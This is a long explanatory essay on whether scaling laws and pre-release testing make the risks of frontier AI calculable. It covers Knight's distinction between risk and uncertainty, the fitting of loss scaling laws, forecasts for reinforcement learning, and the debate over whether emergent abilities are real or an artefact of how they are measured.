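# Whether scaling laws and testing before release make the risks of frontier AI calculable

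## What makes a risk calculable, and the steps from computing power to harm

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A single model can hold a conversation, write software, answer examination questions in law or chemistry and operate a computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the number of people using the leading systems each week at at least 700 million. Before each new model comes out, its developer (and sometimes a government) has to judge whether its dangers are small enough to accept.

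Much of the evidence for that judgement comes from scaling laws and pre-deployment evaluation. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, training data or computing power, and it lets a developer forecast some of a model's properties before building it. Pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities and behaviour before release. Some researchers think this evidence turns the dangers of frontier AI into ordinary risks, which people can estimate and manage as they do those of a chemical plant. Others think the most important effects appear only after release, so every release is an experiment on the public.

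### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. A motor insurer faces risk. It does not know which of its customers will crash next year, but it can use its records of many similar drivers to estimate fairly closely how many will. Someone who opens the first café on a quiet street faces uncertainty, because there are no records of similar cafés on similar streets from which to estimate its chance of success.

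Knight attributed the difference to the insurer's ability to group similar cases, whereas the café owner's case is too nearly unique to group. Knight allowed an exception for unique cases where someone can work out a real probability another way, as a gambler can for a game played only once. Calculating the risks of frontier models depends heavily on that exception, because each new model is in some respects the first of its kind and has no accident record.

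The insurer and the café owner can list what might happen. Ignorance means that some of the possible outcomes are missing from the list. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), which draws on case studies of hazards that regulators were slow to act on, gives the example of CFCs, the gases once used to cool household refrigerators. They were fairly inert and, by the usual tests, less hazardous than the substances they replaced. Nobody had listed an ozone hole as a possible outcome until 1974, when scientists proposed a mechanism by which such gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. A careful assessor in 1950 could have correctly concluded that the gases posed little risk of poisoning or fire, and still have missed the danger to the ozone layer.

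Engineers have a compact way of writing down what a calculation needs. According to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. The answers form a set of triplets,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the size of the damage. Many engineers shrink this to one number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook page, gives the common version, probability multiplied by consequences. Kaplan and Garrick thought the product misleading. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths and the certainty of a single death both come to one expected death, and hardly anyone would regulate them alike. They preferred to keep a whole curve, which shows for every level of damage the probability of reaching it or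 worse. For frontier AI the curve is the better tool, since some of the feared harms are improbable and very large.

If an analyst can list every scenario with its probability and the size of its harm, they face a risk in Knight's sense. If they know the scenarios and the size of each harm but have no basis for the probabilities, they face uncertainty. They face ignorance if some scenarios are missing from the list, and studying the listed ones more carefully will not reveal that.

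This division is not clear-cut. Kaplan and Garrick treated probability as a degree of belief and concluded that people who lack data have no choice but to use it. On that view an analyst can always supply a probability, so no uncertainty is unmeasurable in Knight's sense. The European Environment Agency instead held that uncertainty begins where the probabilities lack an adequate basis in evidence or theory. The two positions are compatible. Anyone can assign a probability of 5% to "the model helps someone to make a weapon", but the risk is calculable only if evidence constrains that figure enough that informed people who began with very different estimates would end up with similar ones.

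### Experimental technologies and the control dilemma

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) defines a technology as experimental if there is too little operational experience with it for anyone to assess its benefits and risks on that basis. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in camera and display, was experimental. A laboratory could test the battery but could hardly establish how people would react to talking with someone who might be filming them. A new bridge of a known design is not experimental, because engineers have long watched similar bridges carry traffic.

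In Van de Poel's account, a technology can be experimental with regard to some of its effects and not others. People have run nuclear reactors for more than fifty years, so nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but storing its waste, which has to stay safe for up to 10,000 years, still is.

If people learn the effects of a technology mainly by using it, they may learn too late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called this problem the dilemma of control in 1980. He argued that society can still steer a technology early on but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the motor car. Changing its design and use would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could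 foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time these problems were obvious, decades later, the car had become very hard to change.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that prediction comes in degrees. People in 1990 could not foresee everything about the electric car, but they could foresee far more than their predecessors had about the car in 1908. Croy also argued that Collingridge's remedy, which was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, itself requires some prediction. Making decisions easy to correct costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be.

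Policymakers face a similar dilemma with AI, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Because capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects arrives slowly, acting early may entrench useless or harmful rules, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

Whether a risk can be calculated matters morally, because calculable and incalculable dangers call for different rules. A regulator can set a limit on a calculable risk, for instance by requiring that a plant's chance of a major leak stay below one in a million per year. Without a calculation, the regulator has no trustworthy figure to compare with the limit. People may also be unable to give informed consent, because the information a rational person would want before agreeing may not exist.

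Van de Poel therefore drew on the ethics of research on human subjects to derive sixteen conditions for introducing an experimental technology. These require, among other things, that someone monitor the effects and be able and willing to stop, that the introduction grow in deliberate steps, that a democratically legitimate body approve it, and that the people involved know about it and can withdraw. He asked only that social benefits be reasonable to expect, rather than that the ratio of benefit to risk be favourable, because working out that ratio takes knowledge that is missing. On his account, the conditions apply because operational experience is lacking, which leaves open whether a good enough forecast could replace that experience.

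### From computing power to harm

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers call these strengths weights, or parameters, and measure a model's size by their number. Training adjusts the weights automatically. In the first and longest stage, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the network, which assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The training program compares these probabilities with the piece that follows and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

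If the network gave the true next piece a probability p, the error for that piece is −ln p. This is close to 0 when p is close to 1, about 0.7 when p is one half, and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The training loss is the average of these errors.

Computing power, or "compute", here means the number of calculations that go into this process. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then train the model further on selected examples and reward it for good answers. They can also let it calculate for longer each time someone uses it. An increasing share of recent progress has come from these later steps, so the size of the first training run is a less reliable guide to ability than it once was.

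A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. MMLU, a widely used one, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Researchers call a model's result on a particular task its downstream performance, to distinguish it from the loss. Pre-deployment evaluation uses benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and look for dangerous behaviour. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on the results.

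Several steps separate computing power from any harm to the public, and anyone who wants to calculate that harm has to account for each one. The table traces these steps for a hypothetical model that is good at finding flaws in software.

| Link | What the forecaster has to predict | In the imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power to training loss | How far the average error falls as training grows | The loss of a model trained with ten times the computing power |
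| Loss to task score | What a lower average error means for one particular task | The share of planted flaws the model finds in test programs |
| Task score to capability in real use | What people can do with the model outside the test | Whether an intruder with the model gets into a hospital's computers |
| Capability to individual harm | How often people try, how often they succeed, and what it costs the victims | Cancelled operations, stolen records |
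| Individual harm to effect on society | How institutions and other people respond | Hospitals go back to paper, or defenders use the same model to repair their systems first |

A frontier model's risk is calculable only as far as each of these links is predictable. Errors in the links also compound. If the links multiply and a forecaster knows each of the five to within a factor of two, the final figure can be wrong by a factor of 32 (2⁵) in either direction. If one link is known only to within a factor of 100, it adds more uncertainty than the other four combined.

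Once a model exists, testers can measure its scores directly, so a forecaster can skip the first two links. But the forecast then comes after the developer has paid for the training, and it still has to cover the remaining links. Bengio and colleagues describe a weakness at this point, an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system is in the world. The same model is also used in hospitals, schools and banks and by criminals, and each use needs its own estimates for the remaining links.

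### The origin of the dispute

The argument over predictability took its present form in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic. They accepted that loss falls smoothly with scale. On logarithmic axes, the measurements lie close to a straight line over several orders of magnitude, and lower loss tends to go with better average results across many tasks.

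Performance on single tasks was harder to predict. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion weights and 80% at 175 billion. DeepMind's Gopher scored below 30% on the multiple-choice test MMLU at every size under 6 billion weights, where guessing gives 25%, and 60% at 280 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to forecast for a given day than as an average for the season. One task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change sharply while overall performance hardly changes. However, Ganguli and colleagues chose these cases to show jumps, and there was no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion weights to show how steeply accuracy rose between them.

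Their own experiment produced a different kind of surprise. The researchers gave language models short descriptions of defendants, taken from records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each defendant would offend again. The largest model, with 52 billion weights, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program built to score this risk. When the description included the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The researchers acknowledged that the data have serious flaws, and the figures are a poor guide to what would happen in a court.

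In this case, accuracy rose with model size, and the racial disparity grew smoothly in models above about 12 billion weights, with no sudden leap. But nobody had built the models to judge defendants, and nobody would have found the ability or the bias without thinking to test for it. Three-digit addition was a listed task with an unknown score, which is uncertainty, whereas the court task wasn't on the list at all until someone tried it.

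Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the predictability of scaling laws leads companies to build AI systems faster, even though the systems' consequences remain hard to foresee. A company can use a scaling law to estimate what a larger model will cost and roughly what it will earn, which makes the investment safer, but it may still know little about what people will do with the model.

People who think the risks are calculable can accept most of this. They can reply that reactor engineers don't predict every leak, but work with classes of accident and estimated frequencies, which has been enough to set limits. They would add that training loss can be forecast, and that some apparent jumps in ability may look gradual under finer scoring. On this view, a developer doesn't need to foresee every ability of a finished model, because it can test the model before outsiders use it. The remaining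 work is difficult but familiar estimation, and more testing should narrow the margins of error.

Their opponents answer that harm comes from a particular person using a particular ability, and that very little about this can be inferred from an average. Testers find the abilities they look for and know how to draw out, so a clean result may only mean that they did not try the right thing. The effects on society consist largely of changes in what millions of people and institutions do once the model is available, which a developer cannot observe in advance by testing the model alone.

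## Predicting training loss from smaller models

Forecasters have a better record of predicting training loss from computing power than of predicting any other link in the chain from computing power to harm. Developers had a commercial reason to work on this problem. A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it compares designs on small models and extrapolates the results to full size.

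### Fitting a scaling law

A team trains a series of small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and records the final loss of each. It plots the losses on logarithmic axes, where a power law (a relationship in which the output changes by the same factor every time the input doubles) appears as a straight line. Then it fits a formula to the points and uses it to predict the loss of a larger model before training it.

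Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of networks with 768 to 1.5 billion weights. Their datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model predicts. Loss followed a power law in model size, dataset size and computing power, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Each doubling of model size cut the loss by about 5%. Making a network deeper or wider at the same total size had little effect on the loss.

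The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted training loss per token, in nats because error is measured as −ln p. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word isn't always predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. A program adjusts all five constants until the formula's predictions are as close as possible to the measured losses. It repeats the search from many starting points in case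 one search gets stuck on a poor answer.

The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the measurements from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original plots, and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded an exponent too coarsely, and a poor setting had made its fitting program stop early. The corrected version is

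L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, to test their conclusions. For Chinchilla, N^0.3478 is about 5,915, so the size penalty is 482.01/5,915, or 0.0815. D^0.3658 is about 27,740, which makes the data penalty 0.0752. Adding the floor gives a predicted loss of 1.974 nats. The table also shows the same calculation for DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and for an imaginary model with ten times Chinchilla's computing power, split evenly between size and data.

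| Model | Weights (N) | Tokens (D) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same amount of computation to train. According to the loss formula, Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. Its size was in line with the advice of the time. The law of Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, and Chinchilla,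 at a quarter of Gopher's size, outperformed it on a wide range of tasks.

They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each training step. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for lowering this rate in every run, whatever its length, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. Both teams had fitted smooth curves to their measurements, and Kaplan's team could not have detected the error from how closely their curves fit.

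The flawed constants of 2022 also show how far off a respectable fit can be. They put Chinchilla's loss at 1.921 nats, 0.053 below the corrected figure. In the table, a tenfold increase in computing power makes as large a difference. They also implied about 70 tokens per weight, while the corrected fit implies about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that error margins as narrow as the published ones would have required some 600,000 training runs. The practical advice still held, because the corrected fit agrees with two other methods that Hoffmann's team had used, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the advice under deliberate changes to the analysis.

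### Forecasts of large training runs

The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is computing power and c is the floor, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using partial results from it, the company predicted the model's final loss on some of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's actual loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI showed this on a graph but kept the model's size and computing power secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

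The team behind Marin, an open project, has since done something similar in public, registering a forecast for a model with 25 billion weights and 600 billion training tokens before it knew the outcome. According to the page for a smaller model in the series, marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast used 300 times less computing power than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. For a loss of around 2 nats, the error would be about 0.004 nats, less than a tenth of the reduction the table gives for a tenfold increase in computing power. The comparison is rough because Marin trained on different text, but it suggests that the forecast was precise enough to be useful.

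One accurate forecast doesn't show that the method is reliable at that distance, and there is evidence that it often isn't. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the standard formula to each of four published series of training runs. They then searched for other sets of constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and compared their predictions at 300 times the largest run. Depending on the series, the estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of the spread arose because the usual fitting program had missed the best fit. But in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still disagreed by a factor of 75.

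These results can be reconciled because the loss curve is nearly flat at large scale, so a small error in loss corresponds to a huge error in computing power. With the corrected constants, multiplying Chinchilla's computing power by 146 lowers the predicted loss by only about 0.09 nats, or 5%. A forecaster can therefore predict the loss of a planned run quite well and still be wrong a hundredfold about how much computing power a target loss will take. Estimating when developers will reach a given loss requires the second, harder prediction.

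The accuracy of these predictions also depends on how carefully researchers tune the small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million weights, some of which train in under an hour on a single chip. They found no visible law when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, a clear but imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so the results of a hasty series of small runs mostly reflect how badly each model was tuned.

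Even the well-tuned laws extrapolated reliably over only about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, small sampling errors grew, and estimates of the floor E varied widely from one sample of runs to the next. Uncertainty about the floor can reverse a practical conclusion, such as which network design is better at larger scales. Lourie and colleagues compared two ways of arranging a network's layers. The second seemed to overtake the first at scales they hadn't tested if each design had its own floor, but not if the two shared one. They couldn't tell from their data which assumption was right.

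The choice of formula also matters. *Skaling* (2026) compares the standard formula with an alternative. On one restricted set of runs, the alternative's error far outside the fitted range was about a sixth of the standard formula's. On the full set, the two did about equally well.

### What the fit assumes

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* explains that fitting a scaling law typically requires models of one family, which differ in size and amount of training but share an architecture and a distribution of training text. A law fitted to models trained on web pages predicts the loss of a larger model trained on the same mix of pages. If the developer adds a lot of code to the mix, the law's constants change, and finding the new ones takes new experiments. Loss per token also depends on how the developer splits text into tokens, so it is not directly comparable between models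 that split text differently.

The standard formula also assumes that the training text is not repeated. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on fewer tokens than their corpus held, so they did not have to repeat any. If a developer runs short of text and repeats it many times, a large network can start to memorise it, and the loss on new text may then rise as the network grows. The formula can't represent this, because its predicted loss always falls as N increases.

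Kaplan and colleagues found that their scaling laws eventually contradict each other. At a large enough scale, the law for computing power predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows, given how little text a run of that size would use. They estimated that this happens at around a trillion weights and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws would break down there or earlier. They saw no deviation from the laws in their measurements, which ended well short of that point.

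A scaling law is therefore a good guide to training loss as long as a developer scales up the same methods. But developers also change their methods, and they now spend far more computing power on the later stages of training.

### Reinforcement learning

Much of that extra computing power goes into reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kind of attempt that succeeded more likely. Here researchers usually track the share of problems solved. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time to find out whether it follows a predictable curve. They fitted an S-shaped one:

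R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after training with computing power C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in the loss formula.) If B is 2, close to the value for the team's preferred recipe, the model has made 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

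The main test used a model with 8 billion weights. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training and extended it to 100,000, and the measured results followed it closely. They also extrapolated successfully from 16,000 hours to 45,000 for a larger model. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02.

These forecasts held, but only over a factor of two or three, compared with 300 for Marin and 10,000 for OpenAI in the first stage of training. They covered maths problems held back from the collection that the model trained on, with a smaller trial on programming. They worked only for stable training methods, and different methods had different ceilings. Doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which nobody could have predicted from earlier curves. Khatri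 and colleagues also noticed that some runs with small batches of problems stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on the held-back problems kept rising.

Performance on other subjects is harder to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave two models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Even within maths, models often solved more problems on a single attempt after training but fewer when they had 1,024 attempts at each. Cheng and colleagues also fitted curves to the early part of training and found that the accuracy with which these predicted the rest varied with the training problems and the subject of the test. A developer can thus forecast progress on the kind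 of problem it trains for, at least a short way ahead, without learning much about the effects on other subjects.

### From nats to abilities

A developer that forecast its next model's loss perfectly would know the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Because the loss L is an average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to each correct token, this typical probability (the geometric mean) is e^(−L). For Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.974, it is about 13.9%. Lowering the loss by 0.1 nats would raise it to 15.4%, an increase of about 10% (a factor of e^0.1). By the corrected formula, that improvement would take about 300 times Chinchilla's computing power.

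Very different changes in a model can lower its average loss by the same 0.1. It might become slightly better at predicting every token. Or it might stay the same on 49 tokens out of 50 and raise the probability it gives the correct token from 0.6% to 90% on the fiftieth, which could be part of a step in a calculation or of the line of code that makes a program work. Kaplan and colleagues saw this problem in 2020 and compared the loss to the total output of an economy, which can grow smoothly for decades without anyone being able to tell from the total which technologies are behind the growth.

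The loss formula gives Gopher and Chinchilla losses only 0.026 nats apart, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. The formula could not have predicted the size of that gap or which subjects it would come from. It has no term for any particular ability, even one that improves gradually, so this limit applies regardless of the separate dispute over whether some abilities arrive suddenly.

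Loss is still informative when the training data stay fixed. Lourie and colleagues, building on earlier work, report that models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if nobody can predict which abilities those will be. A developer can therefore compare two such designs by their loss alone. This correspondence fails when the data change, and later training weakens it further. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* that a new training recipe can raise the scores attained with a given amount of computing power. Developers usually change both the data and the recipe between model generations.

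## Whether sudden new abilities are an effect of how they are measured

The jump in accuracy on three-digit addition between the versions of GPT-3 with 13 billion and 175 billion weights became a standard example of a sudden new ability. In 2022 a group of researchers collected dozens of similar cases and concluded that larger models gain abilities nobody can predict by studying smaller ones. A year later another group rescored the output of some of the same model families and found steady improvement. The two groups disagreed mainly over how to score what the models had written. The dispute matters for risk because developers want to know whether a large model might have a dangerous ability that they found no trace of in a small one.

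### The published jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. On a graph of score against computing power, the line stays flat at the level of random guessing and then climbs steeply.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" drew on published results and trained no new models. Many of its examples of sudden new abilities came from few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved examples before a question and the model continues the pattern without further training. The main figure showed eight such tasks across five model families, including arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and the multiple-choice test MMLU. The arithmetic task came from BIG-Bench,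 a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks. GPT-3 scored close to zero on it until it reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion.

Some techniques also helped only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only once models had around 100 billion weights. Extra training on written instructions made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks but improved much larger ones.

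Flat scores across model sizes can mislead even a model's developers. Word in Context, one of the eight tasks, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suspected the design of the network or the way they had trained it. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later beat chance at 540 billion weights, so GPT-3's problem had been a lack of scale.

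The size at which an ability appeared also depended on the model's training. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion weights, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, possibly because PaLM's training data were better.

Wei and colleagues anticipated this objection, warning that a test which accepts only a perfect answer can make many small improvements look like one large one. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already falling in models whose accuracy was still near chance. They thought the scoring explained only part of the pattern, since accuracy also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long, exact answer. The model size at which accuracy would rise sharply also could not be predicted from the loss.

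### Rescoring the same abilities

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned that warning into a testable explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and p rises smoothly as the model grows. If the answer has n tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is pⁿ. The expected number of wrong tokens is n(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The table shows this for a ten-token answer.

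| Per-token accuracy (p) | Loss per token (−ln p) | Expected wrong tokens | Perfect answers (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the model stops making three of its five mistakes, but its exact score rises by only 11 percentage points. When accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the model makes one and a half fewer mistakes, and its exact score rises by 49 points. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gives about one perfect answer in a thousand, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and a tester could easily conclude that it can't do the task at all.

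Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by giving two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions to the four GPT-3 models then open to the public, which had between 350 million and 175 billion weights. When they counted only exact answers, the models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly if the answer was four or five digits long. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement was gradual. With a much larger set of questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer, roughly as pⁿ.

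They next looked at the BIG-Bench cases that Wei had labelled by hand as emergent. More than 92% of these came from two of the 39 preferred metrics: exact string match, which gives a point only for a perfect answer, and multiple choice grade, which gives one only if the model's top choice is correct. That share would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those two metrics anyway. In a better test, the team kept the task and the model fixed and changed the metric. On multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA had seemed to jump, they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

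In their last experiment, they produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, and for some cutoffs a new "ability" appeared suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a group correctly.

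The vision experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created all the published jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly left open that language models may have real emergent abilities. The US House Science Committee was less careful and wrote that the 2022 paper had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

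### Objections to the new scores

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) doubted that edit distance measures arithmetic ability at all. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Edit distance gives that answer partial credit because it looks similar to the correct one, but that similarity is of little use in a sum.

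They also objected to the cutoff for counting a case as emergent in the wider BIG-Bench analysis. Schaeffer and colleagues divided the gap between a model family's best and worst scores by its typical step from one size to the next, and Berti and colleagues report that only a result above 100 counted. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall well below that cutoff, at 8.5 (a gap of 85 points divided by a typical step of 10), although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

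Another objection was that results on the larger arithmetic test look smooth only because they are graphed on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more room than one from 1% to 10%. This is a fair objection to the claim that scores did not jump, but a weaker one to the claim that the jump was predictable, because a forecaster can extend a straight line on a logarithmic axis as well as on any other. The evidence for predictability is still limited, because there was no model between 6.7 and 175 billion weights, a factor of 26, and four points are too few to show much about the shape of the curve across that gap.

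### Hindsight and harm

To test whether new abilities are predictable, a forecaster has to choose the measure and publish the prediction before the larger model exists. CSET points out that researchers devised the smooth metrics only after seeing the jumps. With about 40 metrics to choose from, someone who knows the result can usually find one that makes the improvement look gradual. Schaeffer and others have since tried to forecast task scores in advance.

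Even with the right measure, converting a forecast back into a rate of exact answers magnifies its errors. Suppose a developer forecasts a per-token accuracy of 0.93 and the model reaches 0.96. For ten-token answers, the developer would predict that 48% are entirely correct, and the actual figure would be 66%. For hundred-token answers, the prediction would be 0.07% and the actual figure 1.7%, about 24 times higher. The calculation also assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. For example, a model that learns to carry digits may correct several positions in a sum at once.

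The exact score is also often more closely related to harm. A program written to break into a hospital's computers usually achieves nothing if one of its ten steps is wrong, so the victim's risk follows the last column of the table. CSET likewise argues that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that can't. A risk analyst who reported only that the average number of mistakes was falling steadily would be correct but would miss the point at which the attacks started to work.

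But attackers don't have to succeed the first time. At a per-token accuracy of 0.80, a single attempt succeeds 11% of the time. If the attempts are independent and the attacker can see which one worked, twenty attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, the same as a single attempt at 0.99. Someone who can repair the last two steps by hand may manage with an even less accurate model. The relevant measure therefore depends on who is using the model and how easily they can try again. A benchmark that allows one attempt can make the danger seem to arrive later and more suddenly than it does.

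### Jumps that survive a change of metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve tasks. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of examination questions and two of maths word problems, every model, whatever its size, scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which its scores began to improve.

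The threshold remained when the researchers used continuous measures on the examination questions. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, consistent with the argument from metrics, but only towards 0.75. A model scores 0.75 by giving each of four options a probability of 25%, since (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The models had been giving too much probability to wrong answers and were learning to spread it evenly across the options. Wei and colleagues had found something similar on three multiple-choice tasks. Larger models gave less extreme probabilities to right and wrong answers alike, and the probabilities for right and wrong answers diverged only around the size at which accuracy rose. So a continuous score can improve for reasons that have little to do with knowing the answer.

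Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if it is absent at higher training loss and present at lower loss. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) supports this approach. It trained small networks to recall earlier sequences, and the networks acquired most of the skills at about the same loss regardless of size. Once one model has crossed the threshold, a developer can use a loss forecast to estimate when the next model trained on the same data will cross it. But the developer still can't predict the first crossing from the task score, and a loss threshold of 2.2 doesn't apply to a model trained on different text.

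Whether a network gains an ability also depends partly on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that could not. As size increased, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. The runs still split into two groups when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

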